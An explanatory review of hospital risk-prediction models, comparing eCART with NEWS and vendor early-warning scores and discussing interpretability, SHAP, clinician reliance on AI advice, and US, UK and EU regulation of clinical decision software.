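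Three of the scores were proprietary: eCARTv5, the boosted model with 97 predictors; the Epic Deterioration Index, from the hospitals' EHR vendor; and the Rothman Index, which combines 26 measurements. The other three were public scores that a nurse can add up by hand: NEWS, its successor NEWS2, and the older MEWS. Each time the record system stored an Epic score, the researchers took the latest value of the other five, so that all six predicted from the same moment. They then drew one moment at random from each stay, repeated the draw 100 times, and measured how well each score ranked patients who deteriorated within 24 hours above those who did not.

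The AUROC was 0.895 for eCART, 0.831 for NEWS2, 0.829 for NEWS, 0.828 for the Rothman Index, 0.808 for the Epic index and 0.757 for MEWS. eCART had the highest AUROC at all seven hospitals. NEWS and NEWS2 did not differ significantly.

The researchers also counted alerts, which makes the gap of 0.066 between eCART and NEWS easier to picture. They matched the scores to NEWS cut-offs of 5 for moderate risk and 7 for high risk. The table shows their counts converted to a rate per 1,000 stays, 46 of which involved a deterioration.

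| Score and cut-off | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations found | Stays with a false alarm | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 203 | 39 | 165 | 22 hours |
| NEWS, 5 | 318 | 39 | 279 | 31 hours |
| Epic index, 41 | 335 | 38 | 297 | 31 hours |
| eCART, 97 | 129 | 35 | 94 | 11 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 142 | 31 | 111 | 8 hours |
| Epic index, 54 | 105 | 25 | 80 | 1 hour |

At the lower cut-offs, eCART and NEWS find almost the same number of deteriorating patients, but eCART raises 114 fewer false alarms per 1,000 stays. At the higher cut-offs, eCART finds four more deteriorating patients per 1,000 stays and raises 17 fewer false alarms. If doctors would accept nine unnecessary visits for each useful one, as on the ward in the first section, the net benefit at the higher cut-offs is 0.025 per patient for eCART and 0.019 for NEWS. This difference is equivalent to finding six more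 deteriorating patients per 1,000 stays with no extra false alarms.

The gap changes again when individual readings are counted instead of stays. At the lower cut-offs, patients deteriorated within 24 hours of 17.3% of the eCART readings that would have triggered an alert, compared with 9.5% for NEWS and 6.3% for Epic. At the higher cut-offs, the figures were 23.3%, 19.1% and 14.5%, so most alerts would have been false with every score.

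NEWS gave earlier warnings than eCART at the lower cut-off, but it did so by flagging nearly a third of all patients. The Epic index at its higher cut-off gave a median warning of one hour. Edelson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of starting to deteriorate, so a warning that late leaves staff little time to act.

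These results don't show how much of the advantage came from boosting, because eCART had 97 predictors and NEWS had seven, and nobody refitted NEWS or fitted a regression with eCART's inputs. Edelson and colleagues credit both the boosting and the extra inputs. Two of eCART's most heavily weighted inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores uses. Neither needs a complex calculation, so a hospital could add both to a points score, although nurses would have to look back through the chart or let software do it.

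The results also don't show that a hand-calculated score beats complex models in general. NEWS did better than the Epic index, but according to Yale New Haven Health (2024), eCART was the only one of the six to use advanced machine learning. In two of three earlier studies at other academic hospitals, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS. Those studies defined deterioration differently, and one counted calls to the rapid response team. Staff in that study could see the Epic score, which may have prompted those calls.

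The comparison may also have favoured eCART. Edelson owns part of the company that sells it, and she and Churpek hold patents on it. The researchers calculated eCART and the public scores afterwards from stored records, whereas the Epic and Rothman scores ran live. If a nurse acted on a live warning and prevented a deterioration, the warning counted as a false alarm. The ranking was similar at hospitals that sent these warnings to nurses' phones and those that did not, which suggests the effect was small. An independent team should still repeat the comparison with all six scores running live.

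### The hospitals' decision

Yale New Haven Health switched to eCART. According to a staff notice, *New tool will help clinical staff intervene earlier*, the model would launch at the largest hospital in January 2024, reach the others over the spring, and replace both the Epic and Rothman indices. When the study came out that October, Deborah Rhodes, the health system's chief quality officer and one of the study's authors, confirmed that the choice was based on these findings. A later conference abstract, *Multicenter impact of a real time early warning system on mortality*, describes the staggered launch at all seven hospitals.

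Yale Daily News reports that hospital staff had responded inconsistently to Rothman alerts and that Epic offered its own index at no extra cost. NEWS was also free, and it was more accurate than both the Rothman and Epic indices. The health system still judged eCART's accuracy to be worth the work of connecting 97 predictors.

Early reports from daily use broadly agree with the study, though clinicians seem to get less advance warning. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Yale New Haven Health uses eCART to support clinicians and patients*, even the largest hospital seldom has more than 20 to 30 flagged patients at once, and the warning comes an average of about four hours before a critical event. The study's figure of 11 hours is not directly comparable because it is a median and may use a different cut-off.

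### Why a simple model can come so close

Noise in medical data may explain why a flexible model gains so little over a simple one when both use the same predictors. Two patients with identical measurements often have different outcomes, and no model can tell them apart from those measurements.

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set is all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the lowest. Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues have since argued that when this set is large, it probably includes a simple model, and that noise in the data tends to make the set larger.

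Noise can shrink the difference in accuracy between two rules for flagging patients. Suppose the rules disagree about 100 of 1,000 patients. If the first rule were right about all 100, it would make 100 fewer errors than the second. But if similar patients vary so much that the first rule is right about only 60, the second is right about the other 40, and the lead falls to 20 errors. A margin of 2 percentage points would then put both rules in the Rashomon set. Random variation in a test of 1,000 patients could also make the lead appear to be anywhere from about 1 to 39 errors, so researchers could hardly tell which rule was better.

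A hospital loses little accuracy by choosing a short score over a boosted model. Hu lists four features of clinical data that favour regression: small or moderate samples, a lot of noise, few predictors, and mostly linear effects.

The argument depends on several conditions. First, the set must contain a simple model. A large set is likely to contain one but may not, and some sets are small, as with the falling trees for heart disease. Someone must also find the simple model, and rounding a regression's coefficients may not produce it.

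The noise must also be real, and some of what looks like noise is information the model lacks. Two patients with the same breathing rate now may have had very different rates six hours ago. Adding the trend separates them, which may partly explain why eCART performs better than NEWS. A points score that is nearly as accurate as the best seven-predictor model may therefore be much less accurate than the best 97-predictor model.

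Finally, the gap in accuracy has to be small in clinical terms. At Yale New Haven, the difference between an AUROC of 0.83 and one of 0.895 meant 114 false alarms per 1,000 stays, though a researcher might consider the two scores close. Aslam and colleagues cite Rudin's view that hospitals should prefer an interpretable model unless a complex one has a decisive advantage that careful work on the predictors can't match. Nobody has published an interpretable model built from eCART's trend predictors and tested on the same patients, so it is unknown whether eCART has such an advantage.

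### When complexity pays

A complex model may need more patients to learn from than a small hospital has. Hu cites a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many patients with the outcome per candidate predictor as logistic regression. By the standard of 25 patients with the outcome per predictor, a seven-predictor regression needs 175, and a random forest might need 3,500. At Yale New Haven's rate of deterioration, the regression would need data from about 3,800 stays and the forest from 76,000. The seven hospitals together have 76,000 stays in about a year, but a hospital with 4,000 a year would need 19 years.

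With too few patients, a model's predictions for individuals also become unstable. If researchers repeated the whole model-building procedure on another sample of the same size from the same population, the same person could get a very different predicted risk. Regressions can be unstable too. A 2023 review cited by Hu found that 73% of regression models for yes-or-no outcomes were built on fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

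Complex models have their clearest advantage on data that do not come as a table of meaningful predictors, such as heart tracings and scans. A doctor can learn nothing about a patient from a single voltage in a tracing or a single pixel in a scan. The neural network in the first section estimates the probability of atrial fibrillation from a tracing with a normal rhythm, in which a cardiologist would see no feature to assign points to in a simple score. Hu considers machine learning's superiority clear for medical images and text but unproven for tables.

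Notes are a partial exception, because a complex program can turn them into simple predictors, as HACHI does. This works if the useful information fits into a few yes-or-no questions, but it would miss a signal that nobody can put into words. Few researchers have looked for such a signal in delirium, where notes ought to help because nurses describe confusion in them. Only eight of the 29 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed used text, and several of those used it to identify who had delirium, not to predict it.

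Complex models may also have an advantage when measurements are taken frequently over time. Among the delirium studies, a recurrent network reached an AUROC of 0.91 for the next 12 hours in intensive care, and a model that combined several methods reached 0.95 for the next six. Part of this accuracy comes from the short horizon, since a patient who will be delirious in six hours may already show signs of it. In general practice, where months can pass between entries, Aslam and colleagues' network gained nothing from the timing of events.

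The most ambitious complex models are foundation models. Developers train one on a very large dataset without targeting any one outcome, then adapt it to particular tasks with relatively few examples. This could weaken the argument from sample size, because the model learns general patterns before developers adapt it to the hospital's own patients.

Foundation models exist for both tables and patient records. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a model trained on millions of artificial tables. It can predict the missing outcomes in a new table of up to 10,000 rows within seconds. On standard test datasets, it did better than boosted trees tuned for hours. This is the strongest challenge yet to the rule that small tables favour simple models. But most of those datasets were not medical, and beating boosted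 trees on average does not show how much a hospital would gain over a good regression on its own noisy records.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model called Delphi-2M on data from about 400,000 people in UK Biobank to predict more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses. They tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark. Its accuracy was comparable to that of existing models for single diseases. Its advantage is that one model replaces hundreds, so a hospital that needs only one of those predictions would gain little from it.

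There is less evidence from hospital care. One of the newest delirium studies applied transformers, the type of network behind language models, and large language models to the records of 104,303 intensive care patients. The AUROC was 0.85, and 0.82 in external validation, which is within the range of much simpler models in the same review. In heart surgery, a transformer designed for tabular data had an AUROC of 0.834 in 165,640 French patients and did better than random forests, boosted trees and EuroSCORE II. Magouliotis and colleagues note that the researchers did not test the model outside the original data or report its calibration, and that foundation models are still rare in published work on the risks of adult heart surgery.

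## Must clinicians be able to see how a risk was calculated?

Edelson's comparison gave Yale New Haven good reason to adopt a model whose calculations none of its nurses can follow. Some researchers think hospitals should not use such models for serious decisions, while others think accuracy matters more than being able to follow the calculations. Both sides cite a pneumonia project from the 1990s, in which an interpretable model exposed a dangerous error.

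### The asthma error

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers tried. They also tried a program that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients.

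The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the researchers wanted to use the model to decide who should be admitted. A doctor who followed it might have sent an asthmatic patient home without the care that had made such patients look low-risk.

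The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma error. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they shelved the networks because they could not tell what similar errors they contained. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get faster treatment, so a network might have learned that they were safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression for the next stage. The regression had learned the asthma error too, but they could remove it by changing one coefficient.

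Later accounts often simplify this story. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for instance, attribute the error to a black-box model, although the original researchers found it in a readable model and only inferred that the networks made it too.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The graph for asthma showed the same false benefit. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, so the researchers checked the raw data and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. In these records, 0 meant that the rate was normal or had not been measured.

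This is good evidence for readable models, but the original team also had readable models and still missed the problems with lung disease and chest pain. People are more likely to notice a coefficient if it contradicts something they already know. Reading a model also doesn't reveal the correct coefficient. The dataset had little information about asthmatic patients treated at home, so a doctor who changes the asthma coefficient from negative to zero or a positive number is making an educated guess.

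Whether the asthma effect is an error also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the uncorrected model good for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the care patients usually get. Only a doctor deciding what care to give needs the corrected version.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people making serious decisions should use interpretable models instead of complex models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the complex model perfectly would make that model unnecessary. A simpler explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

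An explanation can also reproduce a model's output using different variables from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a simple model could use race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS did not use it.

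Rudin is also concerned with how people combine a calculated risk with what else they know. If the woman with pneumonia stopped passing urine, her nurse could see that NEWS2 gives no points for this and treat it as an additional reason to worry. With a 97-predictor boosted model, the nurse would find it much harder to judge how much the score already accounted for it. Judges have the same difficulty with COMPAS, which doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this.

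She also argues that staff will often mistype at least one of COMPAS's more than 130 inputs. This problem comes from the number of inputs, and a regression with as many would have it too.

Rudin wrote that she had never found a high-stakes problem that required a black-box model. Her claim is most plausible for tabular data with meaningful predictors, where the accuracy gap between black-box and interpretable models is usually small. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

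### How SHAP divides the credit

Rudin's point about imperfect agreement applies best to explanations that imitate a complex model with a simpler one. It applies less well to SHAP, because SHAP's credits add up exactly to the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk.

Suppose a complex model uses only breathing rate and pulse. Its average risk estimate is 10%, and its estimate for the woman with pneumonia is 24%. SHAP also uses the model's average estimate given only her breathing rate, say 16%, and given only her pulse, say 14%. It then adds the two predictors in each possible order and averages how much each one changes the estimate.

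| Order | Credit for breathing rate | Credit for pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate first | 16 − 10 = +6 | 24 − 16 = +8 |
| Pulse first | 24 − 14 = +10 | 14 − 10 = +4 |
| Average | +8 | +6 |

The credits add up to 14 percentage points, as they should, but they don't show that the two measurements together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. On their own they add 6 and 4 points, and SHAP splits the remaining 4 equally between them. The nurse also can't tell from the credit of +8 how far the risk would fall if the woman's breathing slowed to 18. With 97 predictors there are about 1.6 × 10²⁹ combinations to consider, so programs have to use shortcuts.

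Correlated predictors make the credits ambiguous. To calculate a risk from a patient's breathing rate alone, for example, the program has to fill in a pulse. It can draw one from all patients, or only from patients who breathe as fast as this one.

The choice of method can matter a great deal. A model might ignore pulse and give a risk of 20% to patients who breathe fast and 5% to everyone else. If a third of patients breathe fast, the average risk is 10%. Suppose also that exactly the same patients have a fast pulse. For one of them, the first method credits breathing rate with all 10 percentage points above the average and pulse with none. The second method credits each predictor with 5 points, because every patient with a fast pulse also breathes fast. Both are legitimate SHAP calculations for the same prediction. The first describes the model's arithmetic better, but for a model that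 uses both predictors, it would include combinations of values that no real patient has.

Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP can also be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, where an explanation is most useful to doctors. They add that a predictor with a large SHAP value may only be a proxy for an unmeasured cause.

SHAP is still useful to developers, who can use it to look for suspicious patterns across thousands of patients. Had it existed in the 1990s, it would probably have revealed the asthma error in the neural networks, because it would have given asthma a negative credit in asthmatic patients. It is less suited to convincing a doctor that one patient's risk is right. It also provides no simple way to correct the errors it reveals, whereas the owner of an additive model can redraw a single graph.

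### The case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never met the standard of explanation critics want to apply to complex models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Experienced doctors also weigh factors such as age and other illnesses in ways they can't fully describe or that a colleague might not share.

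Convincing explanations have even led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. London therefore considers proven accuracy more important than explaining how a model reached its result, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks for which researchers have tested it, including in trials comparing it with usual care.

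His reply to the pneumonia case is that a model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk was right about deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide whom to send home. He is right, but someone has to notice that the prediction doesn't suit that decision. Testing the networks on more past patients would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had gone to intensive care too. A trial could have revealed it, but only by sending some asthmatic patients home, whereas reading the rule took less effort and put nobody at risk.

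The comparison with drugs also sets a demanding standard. Drug companies generally have to run trials before selling a drug, but few prediction models have been tested in impact studies. Hospitals that adopted London's standard would have to stop using many of their current models, including interpretable ones.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also favour thorough validation, because they doubt that current explanations can reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heat map on a chest X-ray may show which part of the lung influenced a network most, but the doctor still has to guess what the network detected there and whether that justifies its prediction. Ghassemi does recommend using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

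Rudin has much the same complaint about heat maps. In her example, the map showing why a photograph might contain a Siberian husky looks almost identical to the map showing why it might contain a transverse flute. Rudin and Ghassemi both find such explanations weak, but Rudin would replace the model and Ghassemi would test it better, and a hospital could do both.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still help doctors understand how a system behaves, justify their decisions and make more accurate ones. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also think critics of explainable AI go too far. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical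 system that lacks an explanation. Most prediction models only advise clinicians, so it matters a lot whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice.

### Do people catch more errors?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised study in *JAMA*, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a sound model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as one that favoured pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that influenced the prediction.

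| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias. But showing them recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and even that could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study doesn't prove that explanations fail, because the upper end of the interval would be a worthwhile benefit. It also didn't test a readable model or a list of predictors, which might be easier to understand than a coloured X-ray.

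In the best-known test of readable models, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its estimate. People who saw the coefficients of a model with two predictors were better at working out what it would predict for another apartment. But when an apartment was so unusual that the model was badly wrong, people who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting its error. The researchers suspect the extra numbers distracted them from what was odd about the apartment.

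Nurses know far more about patients than these volunteers knew about property, so the result may not apply on a hospital ward. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that anyone who can read a model will notice when it is wrong.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound scans. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days when they saw a model's prediction, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation. The last improvement could have been due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it.

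In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur, Lee and colleagues asked 63 doctors how much blood to order before an operation, then showed them a model's advice. On average, the doctors moved 50% of the way from their own answer towards the model's when they saw only its advice, 61% when they also saw a SHAP chart, and 73% when a clinical explanation accompanied the chart. SHAP evidently makes advice more persuasive, which helps only if the advice is good. The *JAMA* study shows how much harm clinicians can do by following bad advice.

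Readable models have done better when people had time to study them before use. Clinicians caught the question about brain bleeds while reviewing HACHI's head injury model, and the pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule during development. So the evidence supports having clinicians review a model before a hospital installs it more than it supports showing them the calculation for every patient.

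### What clinicians and patients want

Giddings, Joseph and colleagues, in *Factors influencing clinician and patient interaction with machine learning-based risk prediction models*, reviewed 41 articles on attitudes to these models. Clinicians and patients were positive overall, although the public may be more wary than clinicians. People worried about the quality of the data behind the models and about unintended consequences. Some fears, such as extra work for staff, did not always come true once a model was in use. Few of the studies involved patients or the public. The review could not establish which kind of explanation works best.

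When researchers ask people to choose between accuracy and explanation, the answers conflict. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues asked two citizens' juries in England to choose (*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). After hearing from experts, the jurors generally preferred accuracy in medical cases, though not in hiring or criminal justice. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Danish adults (*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2021), who cared most that a doctor remain responsible for the decision, and next that the system be explainable. The juries had days to consider how lower accuracy would affect patients, which may explain some of the difference.

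In a survey that Padmanabhan and colleagues cite, 84% of physicians considered training in AI tools important for adopting them. A hospital could provide that training without changing the model.

### The US device exemption

US law gives developers a reason to let clinicians check a recommendation. Since 2016 it has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

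- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or measuring system, or a pattern of such signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

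Despite its wording, the fourth condition doesn't require clinicians to see the full calculation. FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe the general method, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs. This advice applies "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". A well-documented boosted model could therefore meet the condition while a badly documented points score fails it.

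In one of its examples, FDA would regulate software as a device because it gives the doctor too little information. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. The doctor has time to consider its advice, but doesn't learn exactly which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most for the patient.

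Urgency can rule out the exemption even when the model is readable. FDA thinks that clinicians facing an urgent decision don't have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA does not define "time-critical". According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. The *JAMA* study would be better evidence, but its clinicians were answering a survey, with no patient waiting. Clinicians evidently rely too much on software outside emergencies too, so having time to review a recommendation may protect patients less than lawmakers assumed.

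In FDA's view, software that gives a single specific output instead of a list of options fails the third condition. But in its 2026 guidance, the agency now says it won't enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The table shows how FDA would treat several tools, some of them very simple.

| Software | FDA's approach | Main reason |
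|---|---|---|
| Calculator for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for consciousness | Probably no enforcement | Simple calculation in routine use |
| Future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement | One appropriate output, with time to review it |
| The same model for the next 24 hours | Device | Too urgent |
| Choice of stroke drug based on a radiologist's score | Device | Urgent and gives a specific instruction |
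| Alert for deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device | Analyses a pattern and is urgent |

The first row comes from FDA's *Step 7 Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications*, an online guide that also covers the APGAR score for newborn babies and the NIH Stroke Scale. The row describes the clearest advantage of simple scores, but the calculation must be routine as well as simple. A new score from RiskSLIM or AgentScore would not qualify at first, even if a nurse could add it up in her head, because it would not yet be routine.

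The FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) puts the 24-hour version of the cardiovascular model under device regulation because it fails the fourth condition. The 24-hour version uses the same inputs as the exempt version, and FDA's reasoning would not change if the developers replaced a regression with a neural network.

For the ward in the first section, choosing a simple score might therefore not be enough to keep FDA from treating the software as a device. A nurse who adds up NEWS2 on paper uses no software, and a program that adds up the points she types in might count as a simple calculator. But an EHR that calculated NEWS2 from repeated readings and sent an alert would closely resemble FDA's last example. FDA would probably treat that alert as a device, as it would a similar alert from a boosted model. However, the guidance is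 not binding, and a developer can propose another way to satisfy the law.

### Disclosure rules for record software

Separate US rules cover what EHR vendors must tell their customers. Since January 2025, vendors of certified record software that offers a predictive tool have had to supply 31 facts about it, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in validation, and how its owner would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

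The government has now decided to abolish both requirements. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised the change in October 2026 as part of a broader rule called HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October, puts most of the rule into effect on 27 December and the rest on 1 January 2027. Hospitals can still ask a vendor for the same facts but will have to negotiate for them.

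ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The source attributes are among the requirements it removes. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC proposed removing them because they had not been shown to be clinically useful. Few nurses are likely to read 31 facts about an alert, but the committee choosing a sepsis model for a whole hospital has much more use for them. Low use at the bedside would therefore be a poor reason to remove them.

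Losing the source attributes matters little to Rudin's argument, because they never showed how a model calculated a risk. It matters more to London's, because a hospital that relies on tested accuracy needs to know who tested the model, on which patients and with what results. It matters most for proprietary models, since anyone can test a published points score.

### Britain and the European Union

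British regulators give simple scores a clearer exemption. The UK medicines and devices regulator, MHRA, says in *Appendix 2* that calculators are unlikely to be medical devices if users can easily verify the result. Its example is ABCD², which adds whole-number points to estimate the risk of stroke after a mini-stroke. More complex scoring tools may count as devices. Canada also excludes simple calculations in routine use, according to EFPIA (2024), the European drug industry's federation. The British test is closer than the American test to Rudin's idea of interpretability, because it depends on whether a person can check the arithmetic.

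The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to give users enough information to interpret the output and to make human oversight possible. It does not require a model that a person can calculate by hand. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's existing medical device rules still apply in the meantime.

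Some simple scores should fall outside the AI Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. A program that calculates CHADS₂ would probably be excluded, since a panel of experts chose the points. A RiskSLIM score is less certain to be excluded, even if it looks just as simple, because an algorithm chose its points from patient data.

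## Are simple models used more, and do patients benefit?

Some of the scores that regulators exempt are among the most widely used prediction models in medicine, but simplicity may not be the main reason. The best-known scores were also backed by a professional body, tested for years and paired with an agreed response to a high result.

### How the established scores spread

| Score | Can a clinician work it out by hand? | How it spread | What it helps decide |
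|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 | Yes | National policy | Whether to call an urgent or critical care team |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | Yes | Cardiology guidelines | Whether to prescribe a drug that prevents clots |
| QRISK3 | No | National guidance and general-practice software | Whether to offer a statin |
| Ottawa ankle rules | Yes, with no adding up | Emergency medicine training | Whether to X-ray an injured ankle |

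In 2018, NHS England asked acute hospitals and ambulance services to adopt NEWS2 by March 2019. The policy was practical because NEWS2 is simple enough to use in hospitals that still record observations on paper. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) excluded machine-learning models partly because hospitals without electronic health records can't run them.

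CHA₂DS₂-VASc extends the CHADS₂ stroke score with points for vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74. The European Society of Cardiology added the score to its guideline in 2010, the year its developers published it, although its AUROC in their own test was only about 0.6. Cardiologists evidently valued an agreed rule for prescribing more than accurate ranking of patients by risk. In 2024 the society dropped the point for female sex.

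QRISK3 estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from 21 predictors. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Gray, Page and colleagues, counts it among tools that nobody could reasonably be expected to calculate by hand. British family doctors use it anyway, because their software fills in most of the values from the patient's record and national guidance recommends offering a statin at a risk of 10% or more. Patients can also see their risk as a number of people in a crowd of 100.

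Accuracy doesn't explain which scores spread either. Liu and colleagues compared five points-based tools on 1.5 million stays at 28 US hospitals. NEWS had an AUROC for death of 0.86 to 0.87, compared with 0.78 for qSOFA (a three-item sepsis score) and 0.76 for the SIRS criteria. A SIRS score of 2 or more flagged half of all patients. A NEWS of 6 or more flagged 36% to 37% of patients but caught slightly more of the deaths. Many hospitals still used SIRS or qSOFA to trigger their sepsis alerts. Both came from official definitions of sepsis, which probably influenced hospitals more than how well the scores ranked patients.

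Xing and colleagues attribute the lasting value of the heart attack scores GRACE and TIMI to their simplicity, interpretability and relatively broad validation. These advantages are hard to separate, because both scores are more than 20 years old and researchers have had far longer to test them than any boosted model. But QRISK3's success is good evidence that a model doesn't have to be easy to calculate, as long as software calculates the score and doctors know how to act on it.

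### Simple tools that few people use

Cancer care has many simple tools without these advantages. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (Medlock, Vivat and colleagues, 2026) identifies 77 models that predict whether a patient with advanced cancer will die within a year or less. Of these, 37 give a numerical score that sorts patients into risk groups, and 26 don't need a blood test. Clinicians still mostly rely on their own judgement, which is often inaccurate and too optimistic. Researchers had externally validated 35 of the models, usually once and in one country, and had not tested the impact of using any of them.

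One likely reason is that these scores don't lead to an obvious action. Doctors can use a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score to decide on a prescription, but when a patient has a 30% chance of dying within a month, they still have to work out what to discuss with the patient and when. Tools in other fields often have the same problem. Gray and colleagues reviewed 130 papers on tools that were in clinical use or publicly available. About half of the tools sorted patients into classes such as low and high risk, but only 35 papers explained how, and 17 of those used an arbitrary cut-off.

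Adding up scores by hand is also a burden, since a ward with 28 patients and observations every six hours needs 112 NEWS2 totals a day. Doctors may forget the rules, too. The Ottawa ankle rules recommend an X-ray if certain bones are tender or the patient can't take four steps. *Clinical Decision Rules "in the Real World"* (Brehaut and colleagues, 2005) surveyed Canadian emergency doctors. About 90% said they used the rules always or most of the time, but only 31% could remember all the components correctly.

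### Trials of simple rules

When Stiell and colleagues introduced the ankle rules at one Canadian hospital, ankle X-rays fell by 28% there and rose by 2% at a comparison hospital (*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules*, 1994). That study was not randomised, but the same group later ran two randomised trials of similar rules, each in 12 emergency departments. The 2009 trial tested a rule for neck injuries. The share of patients who had a scan or X-ray fell from 62% to 53% in departments that introduced the rule and rose from 53% to 59% in the others. The 2010 trial tested a rule for head injuries, and CT scans rose in both groups, slightly more in the departments with the rule. The head injury rule was just as readable as the neck rule, so readability alone was not enough to change what doctors did.

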